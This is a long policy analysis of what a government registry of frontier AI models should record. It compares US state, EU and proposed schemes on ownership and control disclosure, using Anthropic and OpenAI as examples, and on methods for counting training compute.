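# What a Frontier AI Model Registry Should Record and When Entries Should Be Updated

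## What a frontier model registry is and what regulators use it for

A frontier AI model registry is a government-held record of the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. A company files an entry with facts about itself or its model and keeps it up to date. Officials use the entries to learn who is building what and who is responsible for it. Governments already keep such records for many other products. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps lists of drugs, food facilities and medical devices, and chemical makers in the EU must register any substance they produce or import above one tonne a year. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites both as precedents for AI.

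A registry by itself requires developers to submit information but gives the government no power to stop them from going ahead. Under a licensing system, developers must wait for an approval that officials can withhold or later withdraw.

### From the first training run to release

The facts a registry could collect arise at different stages of a model's life. A language model is a mathematical function with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first training run, known as pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the software adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips.

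A hypothetical model with 5×10^11 parameters active for each token and 4×10^13 tokens of training text would need about 1.2×10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) for its first training run. FLOP are the single arithmetic steps that make up training compute, and the usual estimate is six per active parameter per token.

The model produced by that run can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The developer therefore begins post-training, which includes more training on example answers and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well on a set of tasks. Staff and sometimes outside testers run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking. By then, the company's own engineers are often using the model to write code and run experiments, which is called internal deployment. The company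 then releases the model, either by giving customers access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines, or by publishing the weights, which nobody can then recall. Post-training usually continues after release, and new versions follow.

The developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before the first run begins, but it has no evaluation results worth filing until much later. If the duty to file starts only at release, the developer may already have been using the model internally for months.

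### Seven schemes and their status

Two of the seven schemes that supply most of the evidence on registries are proposals from researchers. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that developers describe their largest models to the government in confidence. They set the threshold slightly above the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4, and frontier models now far exceed it. The second proposal, a report by McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, came from the research group Convergence Analysis a year later and lists many more fields for a registry to record.

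The US government came close to running its own registry. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models, and in January 2024 the department sent those companies a one-off mandatory survey. Its draft rule, published that September in the Federal Register (2024), would have required any company planning a large training run within six months to notify the department each quarter. The department would then have replied with detailed questions. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no final rule followed.

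Two separate records in Europe are easy to confuse. The EU AI Act sets up a database of "high-risk" systems, a category based on a system's use, such as hiring or policing. A 2024 survey of registries by Convergence Analysis describes that database as little more than a contact directory. Frontier models fall under a different part of the Act, on general-purpose models. Their providers must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, and must keep technical documentation that the EU AI Office can demand. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, explains these requirements in more detail, and its signatories send the AI Office a Model Report on each such model's risks and safeguards.

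AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 came first, and the governor signed it in September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Under SB 53, developers publish documents on their own websites and report serious incidents to the state, but the law does not create a registry.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this and also requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to file a disclosure statement. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent safety audits, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

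| Scheme | Status, December 2026 | Coverage | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | Proposal | Models near or slightly above GPT-4 | Models, in confidence |
| McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | Proposal | Models above the 2024 generation in compute, size or training data | Models, grouped into families |
| Commerce draft rule, 2024 | Lapsed draft | Training runs above 10^26 operations; computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Runs and clusters, in confidence |
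| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; general-purpose model duties since August 2025 | Models above 10^25 FLOP, presumed to pose systemic risk | Models |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Documents on developers' websites |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | As California; only large developers register | Developers |
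| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | As California, plus audits |

The hypothetical model, at 1.2×10^26 training operations, exceeds every compute threshold in the table. A model trained with half as many operations would fall between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, so its developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations to the American states.

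Congress could still override the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding them in December 2025, a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, so the serious threat is legislation. A House draft from June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override the states and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power would go beyond registration and come close to licensing. As of November 4, 2026, no federal statute set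 general rules for private AI systems, according to a Taiwanese news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

### Where a registry shades into a licence

Some of these schemes resemble licences more than their names suggest. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of section 1428 of the General Business Law, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The scheme is still a registry, though one with a penalty, because the section gives the office no ground to reject a complete and truthful filing.

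Section 1428 also sets a smaller penalty for a missing disclosure statement than the headlines suggest, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs. A full year without filing would therefore cost $365,000 plus that share, and the $365,000 is less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a developer "large". Chip Dispatch links registration to fines of $1 million and $3 million, but *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that those are the caps on what the attorney general can seek for failures such as false statements or missing reports.

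The Carnegie proposal goes further than New York's law, although its text presents registration as a simple process. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and would punish deceptive disclosure with at least de-registration. Together, these rules would let the registrar take a model off the market. This power is narrow because it depends on a deceptive filing rather than a dangerous model, but developers would have reason to take note of it. McKernon and colleagues argue against tying a registry to licensing for now, because they consider safety evaluations and security standards too immature for officials to enforce with confidence.

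### Which fields each scheme asks for

Seven fields recur in the proposals and laws: training compute, training data, the developer's ownership, the location of the computers, evaluation results, the security of the weights, and deployment plans.

| Scheme | Compute | Data | Ownership | Location | Evaluations | Weight security | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Part | Yes | No | No | Part | No | No |
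| McKernon and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Commerce draft rule | Part | No | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Part |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Part | Part | Part |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | Yes | No | Part | Part | Part |

Illinois has no row of its own; on Chip Dispatch's description its answers should be close to California's.

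"Part" covers a range of cases. Hadfield and colleagues ask for a model's size and "known capabilities" without specifying a compute figure or any test. McKernon and colleagues ask for basic facts about the company and general information about its hardware. The Commerce draft covers who owns the weights but not who owns the company, and planned training but not planned release. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report where their large computing clusters were, but the draft rule's list of topics doesn't include location.

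New York and California both require large frontier developers to publish summaries of how they manage risk. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the text of section 1421, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework on its website that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights and manages risks from its own internal use. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report giving the release date, the intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. Morrison Foerster finds that California's requirements for both documents are identical to New York's.

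No scheme in force covers all seven fields, and neither will the two laws that take effect in January. The EU's rules come closest, but they omit where the model was trained and who owns or controls the company.

New York's register will be the first in the United States for frontier developers. Each entry will list the developer's names and addresses, its significant owners and three contacts, but not its models. New York and California both use training compute to decide which developers their laws cover, though neither asks developers to report the figure. New York officials therefore won't be able to tell from the register whether a company's newest model has crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

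That could change without a new statute. Section 1428 requires the filing to contain "all the information required by the office", and Morrison Foerster reads the act as giving the office broad power to add reporting requirements. But the form's listed contents are all about the company, so it is unclear whether a court would let the office add items such as training data.

### What officials do with an entry

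The most obvious use of a registry is finding the responsible party. Suppose the hypothetical model, working as an agent for a customer, breaks into a hospital's network. The state needs a legal entity, an address for court papers and a person who answers the phone. Company registers have long served this purpose. McKernon and colleagues point out that a corporation must name an agent who can accept legal papers, and that it is hard to start a lawsuit without one. New York's disclosure statement serves this use well but does little for the others.

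An entry also lets officials apply a rule to the right models. Most rules on frontier AI start from a threshold, so officials need to know which models exceed it. They also need to know which version an incident report concerns when a model has several in circulation, and whose weights an export control covers. Each entry therefore has to describe a specific model and record its compute and version history.

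Spotting a risk early is harder, and a registry can do much less of it if companies report a model only on release day. The Commerce draft was the most ambitious here, since officials would have learned of a large training run up to six months before it started. Its stated purpose was to assess, for national defence, whether American suppliers could rely on these models, how well companies guarded them against theft, and what hostile groups might do with them. Companies would also have reported the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its flaws, on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

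Entries can also inform new rules. Officials who can see how compute, evaluation results and incidents relate across 20 models have some evidence for setting a threshold. AEI's report makes a related case for transparency laws, which is that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but their list of measures it could support includes licensing, restricted access to the strongest models and mandatory off-switches. Whether or not those measures are wise, the prospect of them may make developers less candid in their filings.

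Hadfield and colleagues also claim that registration separates scrupulous developers from those with something to hide. Because a registry lists only the developers who registered, this works only if somebody notices who is missing. Hadfield and colleagues, like McKernon and colleagues, would therefore require customers to check that a model is registered before they use it. New York's disclosure section contains no such duty, so the state will have to find unregistered developers by other means. Companies of this size should be easy enough to find, but a small group that had obtained a large model's weights would be much harder.

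### Three questions for every field

McKernon and colleagues recommend a minimal registry that includes only items clearly linked to its purpose. They name three dangers: sensitive information, excessive burden, and entries that are inaccurate because developers have reasons to avoid reporting. These dangers and the uses of an entry suggest three questions to ask about each field.

For each field in the registry, an official should be able to name a decision that would depend on the answer, such as whether to open an inquiry, ask for a test, apply a stricter rule or call a different company. "Greater visibility" is too vague to count. A field can pass this test for one use and fail it for another. A contact name, for example, is essential after an incident but useless for forecasting.

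Some registry items are easier to check than others. Officials can compare an owner's name with company records, and a compute figure with the chips and time the run would have needed, if they have that information. A developer's summary of its own risk assessment is much harder to test from outside, which is presumably why Illinois added audits. Officials should not treat an item that nobody can check today as a measurement, but it may still be worth recording when the law punishes false statements, because it documents what the company claimed on a given date and an investigator can return to it later.

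Leaking a developer's business address from a registry would do no harm, but leaking a detailed account of its training methods could save a competitor years of work or help a careless developer build something it cannot control. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Federal law already barred the department from publishing such filings unless the president found that keeping them secret would harm national defence. New York will publish the list of companies that have filed but leave out their contacts, and section 1421 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Confidentiality rules bind officials but do not prevent theft, and a single store holding every frontier developer's security arrangements would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

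## The developer's identity, ownership and control

Large frontier developers file their New York disclosure statements through a portal that opened in November. According to EconoTimes, the portal is run by the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Developers have until January 1, 2027 to register, and Chip Dispatch reports that a spokesperson declined to say what the state would do about any that don't.

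Several terms in section 1428 are loose enough that the wording of the office's form will decide what companies actually report.

### Names, addresses and contacts

The statement must identify the developer, every name under which it does business, its principal place of business and each of its offices in New York. It doesn't have to include a company registration number or the developer's legal form. This omission matters little for a listed company, because its securities filings already identify it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives the exact legal name, state of incorporation and employer identification number on its cover. But the head office address it gives is a private mailbox on Market Street in San Francisco. A mailbox is enough for correspondence, but inspectors need a physical location,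 so the statement should include one.

The developer must also name a first, second and third contact to receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies. The section does not require them to be reachable at night or to have any authority inside the company, so a lawyer in the policy department who answers email only on weekdays would satisfy the statute. In the earlier hypothetical, where the model breaks into a hospital's network, officials would want somebody who can cut off the customer's access within the hour.

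It is unclear whether the list of filers that DIGIT must publish will include their owners. The law requires only a list of "developers", which suggests names alone, but it also excludes contact details, which would be unnecessary if the list contained only names.

### Owners of 5% and owners of 50%

A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so at any time in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50% and past owners need not be listed. In both cases, the statute requires owners' names but not their ownership percentages.

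The 5% item can supply facts that are otherwise hard to get. In June 2026, when Anthropic was still private, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon did not disclose what percentage of the company it owned and that estimates ranged from the mid to high teens. A New York filing at that time would have confirmed that Amazon owned more than 5%, but not how much more.

The look-back covers investors who have already sold their stakes. The bankruptcy estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, held roughly 8% of Anthropic until it sold the stake in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from a marketplace for private shares. If Anthropic had stayed private, it would have had to name the estate in a January 2027 filing. The name could help an investigator learn who had influence over the company when it trained an older model.

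The look-back is poorly drafted, however. It covers former holders of 5% in "such owner or its predecessors", and the only owners mentioned earlier are the developer's shareholders. Read literally, the clause would require a developer to report the former owners of its owners. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, takes it to mean former owners of the developer, which is surely what the legislature intended.

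The 50% ownership threshold for public companies excludes nearly all shareholders. As many as 20 shareholders can each own 5% of a company, but at most two can each own 50%, and most listed companies have no shareholder that large. The rule will identify little beyond the parent companies of subsidiaries, such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI would have to list

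Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, 2026, for trading to begin the next day, so it will file as a public company (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon has 14.6% of the stock and Google has 13.4%, both slightly less once the underwriters' extra shares are counted. Neither holding is close to 50%, so New York's form would omit both companies, even though together they own more than a quarter of Anthropic.

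Section 1428 does not define "interest", and whether the form would omit everybody depends on what that word means. Anthropic's five classes of common stock separate the right to profits from the right to vote. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry a normal claim on profits but generally no vote. The Founder LLC, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a single Class T share, also without a claim on profits, and uses it to elect four of the seven directors.

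| Holder | Share of the stock | General vote | Directors it can elect | On the 50% list? | On a 5% list, if Anthropic were private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | None | None | No | Yes |
| Google | 13.4% | None | None | No | Yes |
| Founder LLC | No economic stake | 50.1% | 3 of 7 | Only if votes count | Only if votes count |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No economic stake | None | 4 of 7 | Only if board seats count | Only if board seats count |

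Anthropic's list is empty if "interest" means a claim on profits, names only the Founder LLC if it means votes, and names only the trust if it means power over the board. The votes reading has some support, because "beneficially own" is a term from securities law that covers anyone with the power to vote or sell a share. Anthropic's S-1 also describes the company as "controlled" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. It would be odd for Anthropic to then tell New York that it has no major owner. But a company could defend filing an empty list, and DIGIT could settle the question by adding one sentence to the form.

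When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it announced that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the new for-profit corporation and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. Later fundraising has changed those percentages. As long as OpenAI is private, it would have to list the foundation, Microsoft, any other investor at or above 5%, and anyone who has dropped below that line in the past five years. To identify that last group, DIGIT would have to decide whether the capped rights to profits that investors held before the reorganisation, instead of ordinary shares, were an interest in a "predecessor".

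If OpenAI lists its shares, most of this ownership reporting would end. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that OpenAI would probably have published its own S-1 by the time Anthropic priced its offering. Based on the October 2025 figures, a public OpenAI would have nobody to report under the 50% rule, unless DIGIT counts the foundation's power to appoint the board.

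### How far securities filings fill the gap

The legislature may have set the threshold so high because public companies already report their large shareholders to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An investor that passes 5% of a listed class of shares must file a notice, within five business days if it wants to influence the company. Anyone can read these notices, so New York would gain little by collecting the same names.

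The SEC's 5% rule applies only to voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic, so their stakes should not oblige either of them to file a notice. The prospectus disclosed both stakes anyway, but only as they stood at the time. If Google doubled its Class N holding next year, the 5% rule would not require it to report the change, and New York's form would not capture it either.

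Securities filings give much better information about control than New York requires. The S-1's cover shows who elects which directors. Shareholders need that information before they buy, and a registry can copy it or link to it. Private developers have no such document, so the lack of a question about control on New York's form leaves a larger gap for them, even though they must list more owners.

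The federal government does not hold a list of private companies' owners that New York could use instead. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, most small companies were supposed to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25% of them or exercised "substantial control". Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the Treasury has now permanently exempted American companies. This makes little difference here, since the act never covered large operating companies. The act's wording is still a useful model because it covered control separately from ownership.

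### Control without shares

Anthropic's trust is the clearest case of control without ownership. It has five seats, one vacant when the prospectus was filed, and Zinner reports that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) names the four trustees in office in October, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trustees could replace a majority of the board, which would matter if officials believed that Anthropic's management was ignoring a serious danger. Under most readings of section 1428, none of the trustees would appear in the filing.

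The founders' share also has conditions that a list of names would not show. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders, who include the general public. The share lapses if the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days. A registry entry of "Founder LLC, 50.1%" would therefore become badly wrong if a few founders resigned.

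OpenAI's foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. It would appear on New York's list, which Anthropic's trust would not, because it also owns a large block of shares. But the list would name it alongside Microsoft, which owned slightly more in October 2025. An official with only the list couldn't tell that the foundation, unlike Microsoft, can dismiss the board.

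Investors can also have contractual rights. Several of Anthropic's shareholders sell it chips or computing capacity and help finance it. Zinner describes contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on the financing, which deliveries release further payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

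Contracts can also keep a stake below an ownership threshold. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), the agreement allowed for fewer shares if the full purchase would take Google above an agreed ownership limit, with the rest of the money invested through a note, a form of debt. Some of Amazon's current shares also began as notes, which converted when Anthropic went public. A shareholder list made before the conversion would have understated the stake Amazon was due to hold.

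Governments can acquire the same kinds of power. In 2025 the US government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. The share lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants but carries no claim on profits. Any list based on economic ownership would omit a golden share in an AI developer, as well as a foreign state's investment fund with 4% of a private company and a seat on its board.

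The registry could cover most of these cases by also asking who, other than management, can appoint or remove a majority of the directors, or block the release or shutdown of a model. Developers know the answer, and it would rarely be a trade secret. Collecting lenders' and suppliers' ordinary commercial terms is harder to justify, because they are sensitive, run to hundreds of pages, and would affect few official decisions unless they gave the lender or supplier a say over the model itself.

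### The identity fields in the Convergence proposal

McKernon and colleagues recommend that a registry require eight identity fields and suggest twelve more that it could add. New York asks for more information than they do about ownership but less about nearly everything else.

| Field | McKernon and colleagues | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and trade names | Required | Required |
| Head office address | Required | Required, plus offices in New York |
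| Contact details | Required, including an emergency contact | Required, three contacts |
| Registration or tax number | Required | Not listed |
| Legal structure | Required | Not listed |
| Names of model families and versions | Required | Not listed |
| Whether each version is on the market, and since when | Required | Not listed |
| Ownership structure and parent company | Optional | Owners above the 5% or 50% line |
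| Directors and senior managers | Optional | Not listed |
| Foreign ownership percentage | Optional | Not listed |

They also recommend that every developer of a qualifying model be a legally recognisable entity. The requirement would matter little to Anthropic, but an informal group that trains a powerful model and publishes its weights would need someone to accept legal responsibility.

Their treatment of ownership is hard to reconcile with their own reasons. They want basic information partly so that officials can spot conflicts of interest and undue influence, yet the fields that would reveal these (owners, parent company, board and foreign share) are all optional. They warn that detailed finances, client lists and personal information can be sensitive. That is a fair reason to leave out "major model clients", another optional field, but a weak reason to leave out directors' names, which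 large companies generally publish.

### Registering developers or models

New York registers companies, while both research proposals would register models. This choice is part of a wider dispute about what frontier AI law should regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that legal duties should depend on features of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research, rather than features of a single model, such as its training compute. They think compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and that many of the dangers come from a company's overall conduct, including its security and its internal use of unreleased models.

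Compute thresholds can stop covering equally capable models as training becomes more efficient. McKernon and colleagues' report, which proposes a registry built around models, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model two years from now with an eighth of the compute, and the new model would fall below the American thresholds. A rule based on the company's spending would still cover the developer. Company entries also take less work to maintain, since a developer may release a dozen versions of a model before its ownership changes once.

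One company's models can differ enormously in risk. McKernon and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3 family ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, a factor of 1,400. A company may also offer one model only through its own servers and publish the weights of another. After an incident, officials can't tell from an entry about the company whether the developer can still withdraw the model involved.

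A registry that doesn't list models can miss changes in their ownership, as New York's statute shows. A developer must renew its disclosure statement when "ownership of the frontier model is transferred", but none of the statement's required contents identifies a model. If a developer sold one of its three frontier models, its new filing could be identical to the old one. The buyer might not have to file at all, since a frontier developer, according to Wiley Rein's summary, is someone who has *trained* a frontier model.

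New York's company threshold is $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no product on sale could train the hypothetical 1.2×10^26-operation model and never have to register. A threshold based on research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would cover that laboratory.

The two approaches are easy to combine. A developer could file one entry for the company, with its ownership and contacts, and attach a short entry for each model, with its compute and test results. It would then not have to refile every model when a director changes. New York could start by adding a field for the names of the developer's frontier models to its existing form. Most of those names already appear in the reports that developers must publish when they release a model, and the list would let officials match an incident report to a registered company and a particular model.

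## Training compute and where the training is run

A model's entry would probably begin with its training compute, because that figure determines which frontier AI laws apply to the model. A developer can calculate it from the model's design or from the hardware used for training. Either way, the developer must decide which operations to count, and that choice can change the total more than any measurement error.

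### Two ways to count

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) lets developers choose their own method and describes two. One starts from the model's size:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. For the hypothetical model, 6 × (5×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

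The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many frontier models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, P should be the number of parameters active for each token. If the hypothetical model had ten times as many total parameters as active ones, a developer who used the total would report 1.2×10^27.

The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in a long document. The Commission treats this work as negligible when the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens the model reads at once, which is true of any large model. This looks like a slip, because Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws, which the Commission cites for the formula, compares a twelfth of the number of tokens with the model's internal width, which is much smaller than the number of parameters.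 The omitted work can be large for a model that trains on million-token documents.

The Commission's other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. Suppose the developer ran 50,000 chips for 70 days at 40% utilisation, and each chip had a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. Seventy days is about 6.05×10^6 seconds, so the total is 50,000 × 6.05×10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4, which is again about 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

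Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. Chips run below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data, for one another and for repairs, and outsiders can't see how far below peak they run. At 33% utilisation, the same chips would do just under 10^26 operations in 70 days, and the American laws wouldn't cover the model.

A registry might ask for both calculations so that officials can compare them. If the hardware figure were 2×10^26 and the size figure 1.2×10^26, officials could ask what explains the difference of 8×10^25 operations. Crashed runs, later training or an understated token count might account for it. But developers commonly calculate utilisation by dividing the size-based figure by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed, which makes the two results agree automatically.

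The chip count and running time are the useful part of the hardware filing because invoices and electricity bills can confirm them. At 50% utilisation, the rate the Commission assumes in its worked examples, those 50,000 chips would do about 1.5×10^26 operations in 70 days. A developer that reported 5×10^25 for the same run would be implying only 17% utilisation, and officials could reasonably ask why it was so low.

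Reinforcement learning is another reason to want the hardware figure. The model writes many attempts at each task, which takes only about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may discard most of them. The factor of six therefore no longer fits, and adding up chip-hours is simpler.

### What belongs in the total

The Commerce draft in the Federal Register counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The factor of six and the speeds that chip makers advertise are based on the same convention. A developer that counted each pair as one operation would halve the hypothetical model's reported total to 6×10^25 and avoid every 10^26 threshold, so it is odd that most schemes don't state the rule.

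Precision raises a similar problem because chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and they calculate faster when they use fewer bits. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format, and both the Commerce draft and California's SB 53 refer to "integer or floating-point operations". This keeps the count simple, but a developer using the hardware method must still enter the peak speed for the format it used. Many chips are twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so confusing the two peaks doubles or halves the result.

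The schemes differ more over later training. SB 53 adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run. The Commerce draft also treats these stages as training, but its threshold applies to a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer spends 9×10^25 operations on pretraining and 4×10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.3×10^26, which exceeds California's threshold. Whether the model exceeds the Commerce threshold depends on whether the two stages are one run, and the draft's definition supports either reading. A cumulative rule is harder to avoid, but compute added after release can then push a model over a threshold and force its developer to register it after it is already in use.

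Synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model, can change the total even more. Under the Commission's rule, if the data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the operations used to generate it, including those for rejected samples. Suppose a quarter of the hypothetical model's training text, 10^13 tokens, came from an older model with the same number of active parameters, and the developer kept one token in ten. The older model would have generated 10^14 tokens at about 10^12 operations each. That adds 10^26 operations, raising the total from 1.2×10^26 to 2.2×10^26.

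The same data would add nothing if the developer had published it. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it is hard to tell apart from other public text. The private-data rule is sensible in principle, since filtering helps make the data good, but it is difficult to apply when a company generates text for many projects over several years and uses only some of it to train a particular model.

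A registry also needs a rule for abandoned runs. The Commission excludes compute that improved the model only through what staff learned, such as compute used for exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. A scrapped pretraining run seems to fall under this exemption, unless the new run started from the old weights. A developer that averages or merges the weights of several models must count the compute used to train each of them.

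The Commission also exempts evaluations, the training of reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning), and the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory. The recomputation exemption matters to anyone using the hardware method. A developer that recalculates all its intermediate results performs about eight operations per parameter per token, so counting everything the chips did would give 1.6×10^26 operations for the hypothetical model.

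| Rule | Commerce draft | California SB 53 | EU guidelines | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure covers | One training run | All training of the model | All compute that adds to capabilities | All training of a deployed model |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, but perhaps as a separate run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, with rejected samples | Not mentioned |
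| Abandoned runs | Yes, if the run alone exceeds 10^26 | Not mentioned | No, if only staff learned from them | Not mentioned |
| Merged models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, all the merged weights | Not mentioned |
| Multiply-add | Two operations | Not mentioned | Two, by implication | Not mentioned |
| Permitted error | None stated | None stated | 30% of the reported figure | 10% of an independent assessment |

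Under the EU guidelines, a developer may report training compute of 1.2×10^26 FLOP if the true figure is anywhere between 0.84×10^26 and 1.56×10^26. This range does no harm in Europe, where the reported figure is 12 times the threshold, but it would be too wide for an American law with a threshold of 10^26 because the true figure could fall on either side. The Commission allows it partly because developers have to estimate compute before training ends.

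Under McKernon and colleagues' 10% tolerance, the same model's compute would be at least 1.08×10^26, still above the American threshold. But that tolerance depends on an independent assessor with access to the training logs. It also fits poorly with their tolerances of 10% for the number of parameters and 5% for the number of tokens, which together permit an error of about 15% in the compute of a dense model.

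Neither tolerance helps if companies count different things. In the synthetic data example, an accurate developer could report 1.2×10^26 or 2.2×10^26, depending on the rule. A registry should therefore specify what compute to count before it asks for precision, and the Commission's list is the best starting point because it covers most of what needs deciding. Recording the compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning and data generation separately would also help, because officials could then recalculate the total if the rules changed.

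### How well compute indicates capability

Regulators use compute because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months, according to a figure McKernon and colleagues cite. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that are similar or faster. The research group Epoch AI puts the halving time at about eight months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, works out to six, and an academic study's estimate works out to seven and a half.

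At the academic study's rate of about threefold a year, a developer could match the hypothetical model in three years with 4.4×10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. Meanwhile, Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models, while missing newer ones as capable as those it was meant to cover.

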